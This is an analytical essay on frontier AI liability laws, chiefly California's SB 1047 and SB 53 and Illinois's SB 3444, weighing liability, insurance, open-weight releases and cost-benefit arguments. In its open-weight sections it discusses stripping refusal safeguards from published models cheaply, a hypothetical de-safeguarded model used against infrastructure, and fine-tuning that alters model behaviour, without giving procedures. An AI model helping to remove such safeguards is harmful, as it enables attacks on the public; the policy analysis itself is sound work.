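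In August legislators replaced the perjury penalty for false statements to the government with civil liability. Brookings thought this might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are so rare, but the change did deprive opponents of their most alarming talking point.

### Suits before any harm

Wiener repeated in his July 1 letter to the two investment firms that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred." Brookings also read the July text this way, since it credits the August amendments with ending the state's power to sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. Wiener's account was closer to the amended bill than to the July version he was defending.

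R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* also pointed out that the proposed Frontier Model Division would have had a reason to examine the finances of companies just below the thresholds, to make sure they weren't training covered models. Those companies could then have spent money proving that the law didn't cover them, even if no disaster occurred.

Anthropic asked legislators to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. It drew on its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind in the industry. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy but still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse, and might lock the industry into poor practices.

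Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would write their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a company would be liable only after a catastrophe.

The letter also contained a version of the no-cost argument, four weeks before Calvin made it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anthropic wrote that deterrence should appeal to "honest skeptics," who could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in," though at their own peril. This version is more careful than Calvin's because it doesn't imply that the law is free. A skeptic could save money on precautions but would still have to write a plan and follow it.

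Legislators adopted a good part of the proposal:

| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Civil liability |
| Penalties for breaching safety duties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm, or when there is an imminent threat to public safety |
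| Court orders to stop or change conduct | Possible before any harm | Still possible before any harm |
| Body issuing safety guidance | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models |

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the new text was about halfway between its own version and the original. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," but it wasn't certain. Among other things, it still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, before any harm had occurred. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text applies that limit to penalties but not to injunctions, an exception Brookings didn't mention.

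An injunction can cost more than a penalty. If a developer expects to earn $20 million a month from a new model, an order that delays the release by three months costs it $60 million in revenue, six times the maximum first penalty on a $100 million model. A judge would want evidence of a violation before issuing such an order, and might well refuse if the model seemed harmless. But the judge would have to decide what reasonable care requires without a disaster to learn from, as would the private auditors required to check the developer's compliance every year. Ball thought the state's non-binding guidance would become rules in practice. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar point about the earlier text, noting that courts often treat official guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable.

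Brookings concluded that limiting lawsuits brought before harm occurs "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. A developer that skipped its safety tests could now avoid a penalty as long as nothing went wrong and no threat was imminent. This benefits companies with harmless models, but also companies with dangerous models that haven't hurt anyone yet.

### What negligence law already covers

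Wiener's main answer to the fear of liability, which he gave at the June hearing, was that developers already face more liability under ordinary negligence law than they would under SB 1047. In his July letter, he explained that anyone who suffers harm can sue the developer of a model of any size under negligence law, whereas the bill gave only the attorney general a right to sue, and only over the largest models.

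Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, writing that contracts govern most software use and that California courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses when a contract covers them. That rule exists, but it doesn't help a developer much against the victims of a disaster. People infected with an engineered pathogen never agreed to a chatbot's terms of service, and illness and death aren't purely economic losses. The firm's argument is stronger for a cyberattack whose damage is mostly lost business. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely economic losses from the utility responsible, even though they had no contract with it.

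A bigger obstacle for victims is that a criminal used the model to cause the harm. A court would have to decide whether the developer owed the victims any duty, and whether the criminal acted too independently for the developer to share the blame. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not hold the manufacturer responsible. It argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse, and it described the bill as a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law."

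If the bill strengthened existing law, though, it added liability. A victim who might have lost because the court found no duty would have a better chance once legislators had put one in law. The final bill would also have let the state sue without waiting for an injured person willing to spend years in court, and collect penalties based on the cost of training the model. It would have required developers to publish safety plans, which victims' lawyers could cite against them in ordinary negligence suits.

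Wiener's comparison shows that the bill wouldn't have introduced liability where none existed, but it supports little beyond that. If the bill added almost no liability, it also added almost no deterrence, and its benefits had to come from the plans, tests and audits that developers would pay for in any case. Any deterrence it did add came with higher expected costs for any developer unsure whether its model was safe.

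Critics of the argument also face a difficulty, because developers released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people while exposed to ordinary negligence suits. The threat of liability evidently didn't stop those releases. It may have stopped others that nobody outside the companies heard about, but there is no good way to count them.

### Too much care and too little

Economists have studied how people respond when they don't know where a court will draw the line. In a 1984 article, John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a firm to take too much care or too little. Their reasoning applies to an AI developer roughly as follows. The developer spends x on precautions. The chance of a disaster is h(x), the chance that a court then finds fault is g(x), and the damages are L. It chooses x to minimize

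x + h(x)·g(x)·L

By spending more, a developer can reduce the chance of a disaster, the chance of losing in court if one happens, or both. Suppose the chance of a $500 million disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of losing in court is 50%. The developer's expected liability is $250,000. For $100,000, it can buy impressive documentation that reduces the chance of losing to 20% but leaves the disaster just as likely. This saves $150,000 in expected liability, so the developer buys the documentation.

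Suppose the same developer could also buy a $100,000 safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster by a third but that no court would notice. The safeguard would prevent about $167,000 of expected harm. But the developer expects to pay for only half of any harm, so it would save only about $83,000 and declines. The same uncertainty has led it to spend too much on paperwork and too little on safety. Calfee and Craswell found that a little uncertainty tends to produce too much care, because a small extra effort takes a firm safely past the likely standard, while a lot of uncertainty can produce too little care.

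But if the chance of disaster is zero, both savings disappear. A developer that knows its model can't cause a disaster, and trusts the courts not to blame it for someone else's, has no reason to care how vague the standard is. On this reasoning, Calvin is right about laws that only impose liability after harm. The chilling effect survives when the risks are unreal only if the developer is unsure that they are unreal, fears being blamed by mistake, or faces a state that can act before harm. Critics of SB 1047 had grounds for claiming all three before August, when amendments greatly weakened the case for the third.

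In 1986, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied the different problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. A $5 million precaution would halve that chance and prevent $25 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But the start-up can't lose more than its $2 billion. If it had to pay for any disaster regardless of fault, the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $1 million. Under a negligence rule the precaution might save it $2 million, because a careful developer would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. Both savings are less than $5 million, so the start-up would rationally skip the precaution.

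In an earlier article, Shavell had argued that liability has the advantage over safety regulation when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, but loses it when firms couldn't pay for the harm or would often escape suit. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Anthropic's letter relied on what developers know, while Weil emphasized that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Legislators could respond to the bankruptcy problem by imposing duties before harm occurs, but the developer of a harmless model would then have to pay to comply too.

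### Strict liability and the price of insurance

Weil thought SB 1047 should have gone further and made developers strictly liable. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, he argued, so a developer can follow every standard and still cause a disaster. If the developer has to pay regardless, it has a reason to look for better safeguards instead of checking whether it has done enough to win in court.

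American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. They ask whether the activity creates a significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and whether it is uncommon. Weil argued that training a model with more than 10^26 operations meets both tests, though he expected courts to hesitate to treat software this way.

Weil replied to the objection that strict liability would discourage innovation by saying that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If a model does more good than harm, building it should still be profitable. This would be true if developers collected the full value of their models, but they don't. When a drug company uses a chatbot to find a new antibiotic, the company keeps the profit and patients get most of the benefit. A developer that has to pay for all of the harm and receives only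 some of the benefit may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm.

For a confident skeptic, though, strict liability alone might be the cheapest kind of safety law. A developer would not have to write a safety plan or guess what a court will call reasonable. If its model caused no harm, its only cost would be defending itself against anyone who wrongly blamed it. The no-cost argument therefore works best for strict liability, the rule Ball feared most.

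Weil's full proposal would cost a skeptic more. He wanted punitive damages based on the size of the disaster a developer had risked, so that a near miss could be expensive. He also wanted developers of hazardous models to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to look at a risky model before its release, and could pay victims if the developer went bankrupt.

Supporters of compulsory insurance could make another form of the no-cost argument, that cover should be cheap if the risk is tiny. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 billion disaster is an expected loss of $100,000 a year, or 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. If a developer complained that it couldn't afford the premium, supporters could reply that insurers must think its model is dangerous.

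An insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because it must be able to pay $1 billion on the day of the disaster. If it sets the whole amount aside and its investors want an extra 3% a year for tying up their money, that extra return comes to $30 million a year, 300 times the expected loss. An insurer can normally use the same capital to back many unrelated policies, which greatly lowers the price. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one method of bypassing safeguards may work on several models at once, so the insurer might have to pay all of them in the same year. It also has no record of past disasters to estimate the odds from.

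A high insurance premium wouldn't prove that the danger was real. An investor certain that the risks are fictional could sell the insurance for less and expect never to pay a claim, but might still decline because earning $1 million a year by tying up $1 billion is a poor return, even with no risk.

Insurers don't seem to have worked out a price for such disasters. In PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI recommends compulsory cover partly because it would push insurers to "try to figure out what the risks are realistically." When insurers can't judge a risk, they often exclude it. Ordinary American home insurance, for example, excludes nuclear accidents, although very few homeowners will ever suffer one. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry,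 introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those exclusions also apply to everyday claims such as defamation, so they are weak evidence of how insurers view catastrophes.

Governments can create a market for this kind of cover, as they did for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners buy primary insurance and contribute to a shared pool if damages from an accident exceed that insurance, and the law limits their total liability. According to PPC Land, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Weil warned against copying only the financial half of this arrangement. Regulators understand fairly well how to prevent nuclear accidents, but nobody has a comparable understanding of AI.

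### Developers and the Illinois liability shield

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered protecting AI developers from liability that is harmless according to the no-cost argument. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4. Under the bill, a frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on the model would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. Harm from an ordinary cyberattack that a person planned with a chatbot would fall outside this definition, so the bill would not protect the developer in that case.

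OpenAI testified for the bill. Its spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for very little. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said intent or recklessness was an unusually low bar for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

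In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444, according to a report by the newsletter Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that the company had said nothing about the safe harbor.

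This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required developers to publish a safety protocol and a report only "in order to satisfy" the conditions for the shield, so without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI may have valued another provision, which accepted compliance with European rules or an agreement with a federal agency in place of the bill's own conditions. Six months before Cunningham introduced the bill, Lehane (2025) had asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf for similar treatment in California, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

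The shield had little chance of becoming law. Cunningham said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief, and Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill never left committee. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the frontier safety law that requires an audit and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). According to Legal Examiner (2026), the law leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives injured people no new way to claim damages.

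OpenAI's support for the liability shield in SB 3444 doesn't expose the kind of contradiction Wiener complained about, because OpenAI had never called the risks imaginary. Even a company that did think they were imaginary might want a shield, since it could avoid years of litigation after a disaster that its model had nothing to do with. If it already published safety plans, it would have little more to do to meet the conditions. OpenAI's support is some evidence that developers think liability for catastrophes has a cost, although the company's later reversal weakens that evidence.

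Liability can change what companies do even when the alleged risk is not real, as it did for makers of a whooping cough vaccine. In the early 1980s American parents sued the manufacturers, believing that the vaccine had caused permanent brain damage in their children. Later research did not support the claim. By the end of 1985 manufacturers were struggling to get liability insurance, and only one company was still making the vaccine in the United States. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund and limiting lawsuits. But vaccine makers were far more exposed to mistaken blame than AI developers would be under a law about mass casualties. Doctors vaccinated millions of children every year, and some of those children fell ill soon afterward for unrelated reasons. Attacks that kill a hundred people are rare, and in most of them nobody would have grounds to suspect a chatbot.

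## Open-weight models and the developers who build on them

Almost no start-up or university would have had duties under SB 1047, but many of them build on models that larger companies give away. A start-up can download a model that cost Meta tens of millions of dollars to train, spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it to read insurance claims, and sell the result without paying Meta anything. If a safety law led Meta to keep its next model private, the start-up could not build on that model, even though the law did not apply to the start-up itself.

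Critics of SB 1047 expected it to discourage developers from publishing model weights. The bill would have required the original developer to take care that its model did not help cause a catastrophe, even after other people had modified it. But a developer that has published its weights can't see who is modifying them, recall the copies or restore a safeguard that someone has removed. The surest way to avoid blame for a modified copy is not to publish the weights. Start-ups would then have to pay for a closed model or use an older open one.

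The AI Alliance (2025), an open-source association launched by IBM and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act in a June 2025 letter. It called the duty to anticipate misuse "infeasible" for open models, because the people who deploy them control how they are used. It predicted that leading developers would restrict their releases, so New York companies would "pay more for something they could otherwise get for free" or fall back on outdated models.

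A developer may readily give up releasing a model's weights because the release earns it little. Suppose that goodwill, recruits and free improvements from outsiders make a release worth $2 million a year to the developer, and its lawyers think publishing would add $3 million a year in legal costs. Keeping the weights private leaves the developer $1 million a year better off. If 1,000 start-ups would each have saved $50,000 a year by using the model, they lose a total of $50 million a year. The burden formula leaves out this loss because it counts only what one covered developer pays. The entire $3 million could come from caution about a harmless model.

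Calvin told 80,000 Hours why the loss might be smaller. The strongest version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, had cost well under $100 million to train, so the bill did not cover it. Models below the threshold would keep getting better as compute got cheaper and training methods improved. If a company held back a covered model, start-ups would lose only its advantage over the best open model the bill did not cover.

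A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and warned that this would also hurt safety research and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. People who take catastrophic risk seriously have more reason than skeptics to worry about that harm.

### Complaints that were true, and when

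Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an influential 2018 paper on fine-tuning language models, objected early to SB-1047. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a web browser or a calculator, whose maker can't ensure that nobody misuses it. Fortune (2024) named Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, among the bill's critics that summer. LeCun argued on X that making developers liable for misuse of products built with their technology would stop the distribution of open models. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that Ng worried the mere threat of a lawsuit by the attorney general would discourage big companies from sharing models with small ones.

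The complaint that developers would be held responsible for other people's work was accurate in the spring of 2024. Until June 5, the bill treated a model as a derivative of an earlier one unless someone had trained it "entirely independently." If someone else trained a published model further with ten times the original computation, the first developer was still responsible for the result. SIIA objected in May to liability for uses over which developers "have no control," and Brookings counts this among the bill's real problems.

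At a public event shortly before the June amendments, Wiener promised to fix it. He also promised to make clear that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Legislators needed three attempts to get both rules right:

| Text of SB 1047 | When someone else became responsible for a modified model | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
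|---|---|---|
| Before June 5, 2024 | Only if they had trained it independently | Copies on computers in the possession of "a person" |
| June 5 | After fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original compute | Copies in the developer's own possession, with an exception for open licenses |
| June 20 | After fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations | "A covered model," and any derivatives the developer controlled |
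| Final | The same, if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled |

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed the 25% rule as a fix for the biggest problem with the earlier text. But a percentage gave odd results for very large models. If a model had been trained with 10^27 operations, responsibility would have passed to a developer building on it only after another 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than enough to train a covered model from scratch. The fixed compute threshold adopted on June 20 solved this problem.

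The final rule would have passed responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million and also reached the compute limit. Reaching that limit would have cost about $30 million at the bill's implied price, though people often described spending $10 million as enough. A company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have taken on no duties, and the original developer would still have had to account for what the company made.

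The shutdown duty caused more confusion. On August 6, Li (2024) wrote in a Fortune commentary that a "kill switch" would devastate open source, because programmers would hesitate to build on something that might be deleted. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, replied in a public letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that as he understood the latest version, the requirement didn't apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Li's claim was false.

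The bill's drafting history is more favorable to Li. The earliest definition referred to computers in the possession of "a person," which could be anyone. On June 5 the California Legislature narrowed this to the developer and operators of computing clusters, and added the exception for open licenses. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee dropped the exception and listed "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told the open-source community it could "rest easy" in the same document that set out the new wording. Li wrote while that wording was current, and Brookings calls it ambiguous whether she misrepresented the bill. On August 11 Wiener told Lofgren, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill was "clear" on this point. Later that month, legislators added the words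 "controlled by a developer."

Even on the harsher reading, nobody could have deleted a copy from a start-up's own computer, so a start-up that had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them. A developer that had to be able to shut down copies it couldn't reach would have been unable to comply, so it would not have published the weights. Start-ups that rented access to closed models had more reason to fear a shutdown. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that they could suddenly lose a model if the attorney general obtained an order against its developer.

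Ng's best point, in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), was that a state agency could lower the fine-tuning threshold until small teams had to hire auditors. The June 20 text of SB 1047 would have allowed this from 2027, but in August legislators added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that they also counted only the fine-tuning a person did themselves, so nobody would take on duties because of work done before the weights were released.

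Ng was less careful with another provision. He quoted a duty to protect "all covered model derivatives" from misuse and unsafe modification, with an ellipsis where the committee's summary and the final text have "controlled by the developer". Those words exclude the copies on strangers' computers that most worried open-source developers.

Some claims about the bill were false for every version of it. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm was right that the definition of a derivative had no minimum size. But the duties fell on developers, and a small change to a model did not make someone a developer under the bill. On August 23 the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built around their engine. The bill never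 imposed automatic liability. Calvin, like Wiener, answered that engine makers can already be liable, for example if they passed over a reasonable design that wouldn't explode when someone misused it.

By the time Newsom was considering the bill, the remaining complaint was about the duty to take reasonable care over models that other people would change. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies could not track changes to their code or make sure an off switch worked. The amendments had dealt with the off switch but left that duty in place, and Lemley still expected compliance to be a significant burden.

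### Llama 7

Calvin defended that duty with an imaginary future model, Llama 7. Meta tests it and finds that it can easily exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Meta trains it to refuse requests for such attacks, then publishes the weights. Someone removes the refusals for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility, because it could foresee what would happen. He added that a disclaimer in an open-source license binds only those who accept the license, so it would not stop the victims from suing.

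Removing refusals is cheap. Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury could reasonably decide that a developer who relied on refusals, knowing this and knowing what the model could do, had not taken reasonable care.

The final text covered this example badly. The California Legislature defined a derivative to include unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning stayed below the compute limit but cost more than $10 million. That list leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $2.50. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a court could still have found that the original Llama 7 "materially enabled" the attack. But Meta's lawyers would have had to advise the company without knowing how a court would read the definition.

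Llama 7 is dangerous by assumption, so the example can't show what the bill would cost if the risks were not real. Suppose instead that Meta's tests find nothing dangerous. The bill's sponsors wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and making a reasonable determination about its safety. Meta would pay for the tests and paperwork, then publish the weights. Start-ups would lose nothing, as the no-cost argument predicts.

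Critics replied that tests examine a model as released, and other people will change it afterwards. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, illustrated this with Qwen 2, an open-weight Chinese model. Its answer to a question about the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang called the camps a lie. After an outside group fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, its answer described mass detention and reports of torture. Howard concluded that nobody can show a model to be safe before release, so a law requiring this would end the release of open models above the threshold.

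But the fine-tuning probably just made Qwen 2 more likely to repeat things it had already learned. A developer can check what a model has learned by removing the refusals itself. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it went further and fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. If a model is of no use to an attacker even after this kind of fine-tuning, it doesn't matter that someone can remove its refusals for $2.50.

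It is harder to test for abilities that someone might add later. The California Chamber of Commerce gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. Testers can imitate some of this fine-tuning, but they can't use data they don't have or methods that don't exist yet.

The August amendments offered developers some protection. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. This would seldom help the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train, because hardly any attackers have $100 million. A developer would have a better defense if a similar model was already free to download. That defense is weakest for the first company to release a model at a new level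 of ability, and that is the model start-ups would most want released.

Risk also adds up over time. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used to cause a disaster each year it is available. If the developer of a closed model retires it after two years, the total risk is about 2 in 10,000. If copies of an open model circulate for ten years, it is about 10 in 10,000, although attackers would probably have moved on to something better by then. For an open model, the argument therefore needs the stronger premise that the risk is zero for every version anyone makes, for as long as people keep copies. Few developers could be sure of that, even if it were true.

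Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, made the most measured version of this complaint. They supported the bill's goals but thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, for developers to give responsible assurances about models derived from theirs. They wanted the law to divide responsibility according to who could prevent a harm. This is sensible, but it doesn't always favor the original developer, who alone decides what goes into the training data and whether to publish the model.

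Howard wrote that developers can put safeguards into a system but not into a model. Later research suggests that this was too pessimistic. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them at EleutherAI, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for several small models. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering is only a partial safeguard. But a developer can cite it in court as evidence of the care it took.

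Howard proposed regulating deployment, meaning the use of a model in a product or service, but not the release of weights. This would protect start-ups from losing access, and it makes sense for harms caused by businesses, which can be found and sued. It would do little to stop a terrorist who runs a downloaded model in private to prepare an attack. Transformer reported that Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors at Wiener's event, said such attacks are already illegal but that this would not stop a terrorist organization.

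### Open-weight releases since the veto

In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Ng celebrated Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and blamed "science fiction narratives" for bills like it. Ten months after the veto, Meta, the company at the center of the argument, became more cautious anyway. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued at length for publishing Llama's weights, partly because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." He told investors that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

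State liability was not among those reasons, because SB 1047 had been vetoed, SB 53 was still a bill, and Governor Hochul had not signed the RAISE Act. Meta's change of policy shows that commercial reasons can lead a company to stop wanting to give away its best models, and that it may take the safety concerns seriously without a law.

Other companies have continued to publish weights since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

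Critics of SB 1047 predicted that companies would withhold weights if they had to take reasonable care over modified copies. These releases do not test that prediction, because SB 53 imposes no liability for what other people do with a modified model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control but, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to have that ability. The AI Alliance's prediction that the RAISE Act would be a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York is also untested, because lawmakers rewrote the act to resemble California's before it took effect.

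It isn't clear that SB 53 covers both models. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a model with a trillion parameters can fall below that threshold because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For example, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens (both numbers are invented) needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, 6% of the threshold. Amazon has enough revenue to be subject to the law's full duties, but they apply only if it has trained a model above the threshold.

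Howard warned in June 2024 that restricting open models in California would make Americans rely more on Chinese ones, which he already considered generally stronger than Llama. Two and a half years later, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Ergo trails one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on two coding tests. This happened even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed it, critics would probably have blamed the bill for China's lead and for Meta's change of policy, and proving them wrong would have been very hard.

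## The reverse argument: if the risks are not real, the law buys nothing

Critics can reply that if no AI model will ever help cause a catastrophe, a law against such catastrophes prevents nothing, and whatever it costs is a loss.

Both arguments appeared on Scott Aaronson's blog while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. Aaronson, an academic computer scientist who had recently finished a two-year leave at OpenAI, endorsed the bill in a post titled *In Support of SB 1047*. When a commenter objected that chatbots only put pixels on a screen, Aaronson answered that people who found the idea of serious harm ridiculous should "for that very reason have no objection to a liability regime." A reader called Neil replied that developers would also have to file safety plans in advance, so if the technology turned out not to be dangerous, the bill would have imposed "a deadweight cost with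 no benefit."

If the risks are not real, as both assume, Neil has the better argument, because developers would still have to pay for the plans and tests. A law that costs $1 million and prevents nothing is a bad law, even if $1 million is very little to the company paying it.

Eight industry and advocacy groups made a similar case to the governor in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real." As evidence, they wrote that nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties, and cited research concluding that language models can't acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. But a model that is already good at hacking can help a hacker without teaching itself anything, and the bill's definition of critical harm covered events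 far less severe than human extinction. The economic damage was also theoretical in August 2024, since the bill had not taken effect and no developer had paid anything to comply with it.

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil" for a different reason: existing law prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks. That objection could hold even if the risks are real. But laws against bioweapons punish the attacker and don't require a model's developer to find out whether the model would help an attacker. The firm also had a legal use for the claim that the benefits were negligible, because courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce outweighs its local benefits.

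### A break-even calculation

Few people in this dispute were certain that the risk was zero. Ball, in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, wrote that he and Mowshowitz disagreed profoundly about existential risk from AI and that this drove their disagreement about SB 1047. When people disagree about how likely a disaster is, it helps to ask how likely it would have to be to justify the law.

Suppose a law costs one developer C dollars a year and lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by d. If the disaster would do H dollars of damage, the law is worth its cost when

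d × H > C

If a law costs $3 million a year and is meant to prevent a $500 million disaster, it is worth its cost only if d, the reduction in the yearly chance of that disaster, is more than 0.6 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.3% would be enough. If the chance was only 0.5% to begin with, even eliminating it would not be enough. If the law removes only a tenth of the danger, the chance must start above 6% a year, or about one disaster per developer every 17 years. Someone who thinks the chance is lower than that can oppose the law and still think the risk is real.

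The answer changes a lot with the size of the disaster and the cost of the law:

| Yearly cost to one developer | $500 million disaster | $1 billion disaster | $10 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $560,000 | 0.11 points | 0.056 points | 0.0056 points |
| $3 million | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| $30 million | 6 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |

The first row is roughly the highest estimate of staff time for the RAISE Act, priced at $200 an hour. The last row is for a law that also delays a profitable release. If eight developers each pay $3 million a year, the law has to prevent one $500 million disaster every 21 years on average to break even, or one $10 billion disaster every 417 years.

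These figures leave out deaths. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 51 deaths, just over SB 53's threshold, would count as a loss of about $660 million. A pandemic that killed a million people would count as a loss of $13 trillion. A law costing $3 million would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of such a pandemic by 1 in 4.3 million.

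Nobody can tell a risk that small from zero. At that size, the result of the calculation depends mostly on how large a disaster one imagines. It would also justify far more expensive laws, such as one that made a single developer spend $3 billion a year to lower the annual chance of that pandemic by 1 in 4,300. Supporters who describe the bills as modest wouldn't want to rely on this calculation.

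The calculation also leaves out what start-ups lose when a developer withholds a model, and what patients lose when a useful medical tool arrives late. But some of the required work is useful even if no catastrophe is possible. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, also protects a trade secret, though most developers would do much of this without the law.

Neil thought that comparing California with places where SB 1047 didn't apply might eventually show whether the law had prevented disasters or had never been needed. This would be difficult because developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a safeguard they add for California also protects people in Texas. After twenty years without a disaster, the comparison wouldn't show whether supporters were right to credit the law or critics were right to call it a waste.

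### What a safety test is worth

Supporters can answer that calling the law a "deadweight cost" relies on hindsight. A biopsy that finds no cancer still tells the patient something useful, and it would be a waste only if the doctor had already known the answer. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that if legislators wait until the danger is "incredibly clear," they will be too late, because the models improve very quickly and passing a law takes a year or more.

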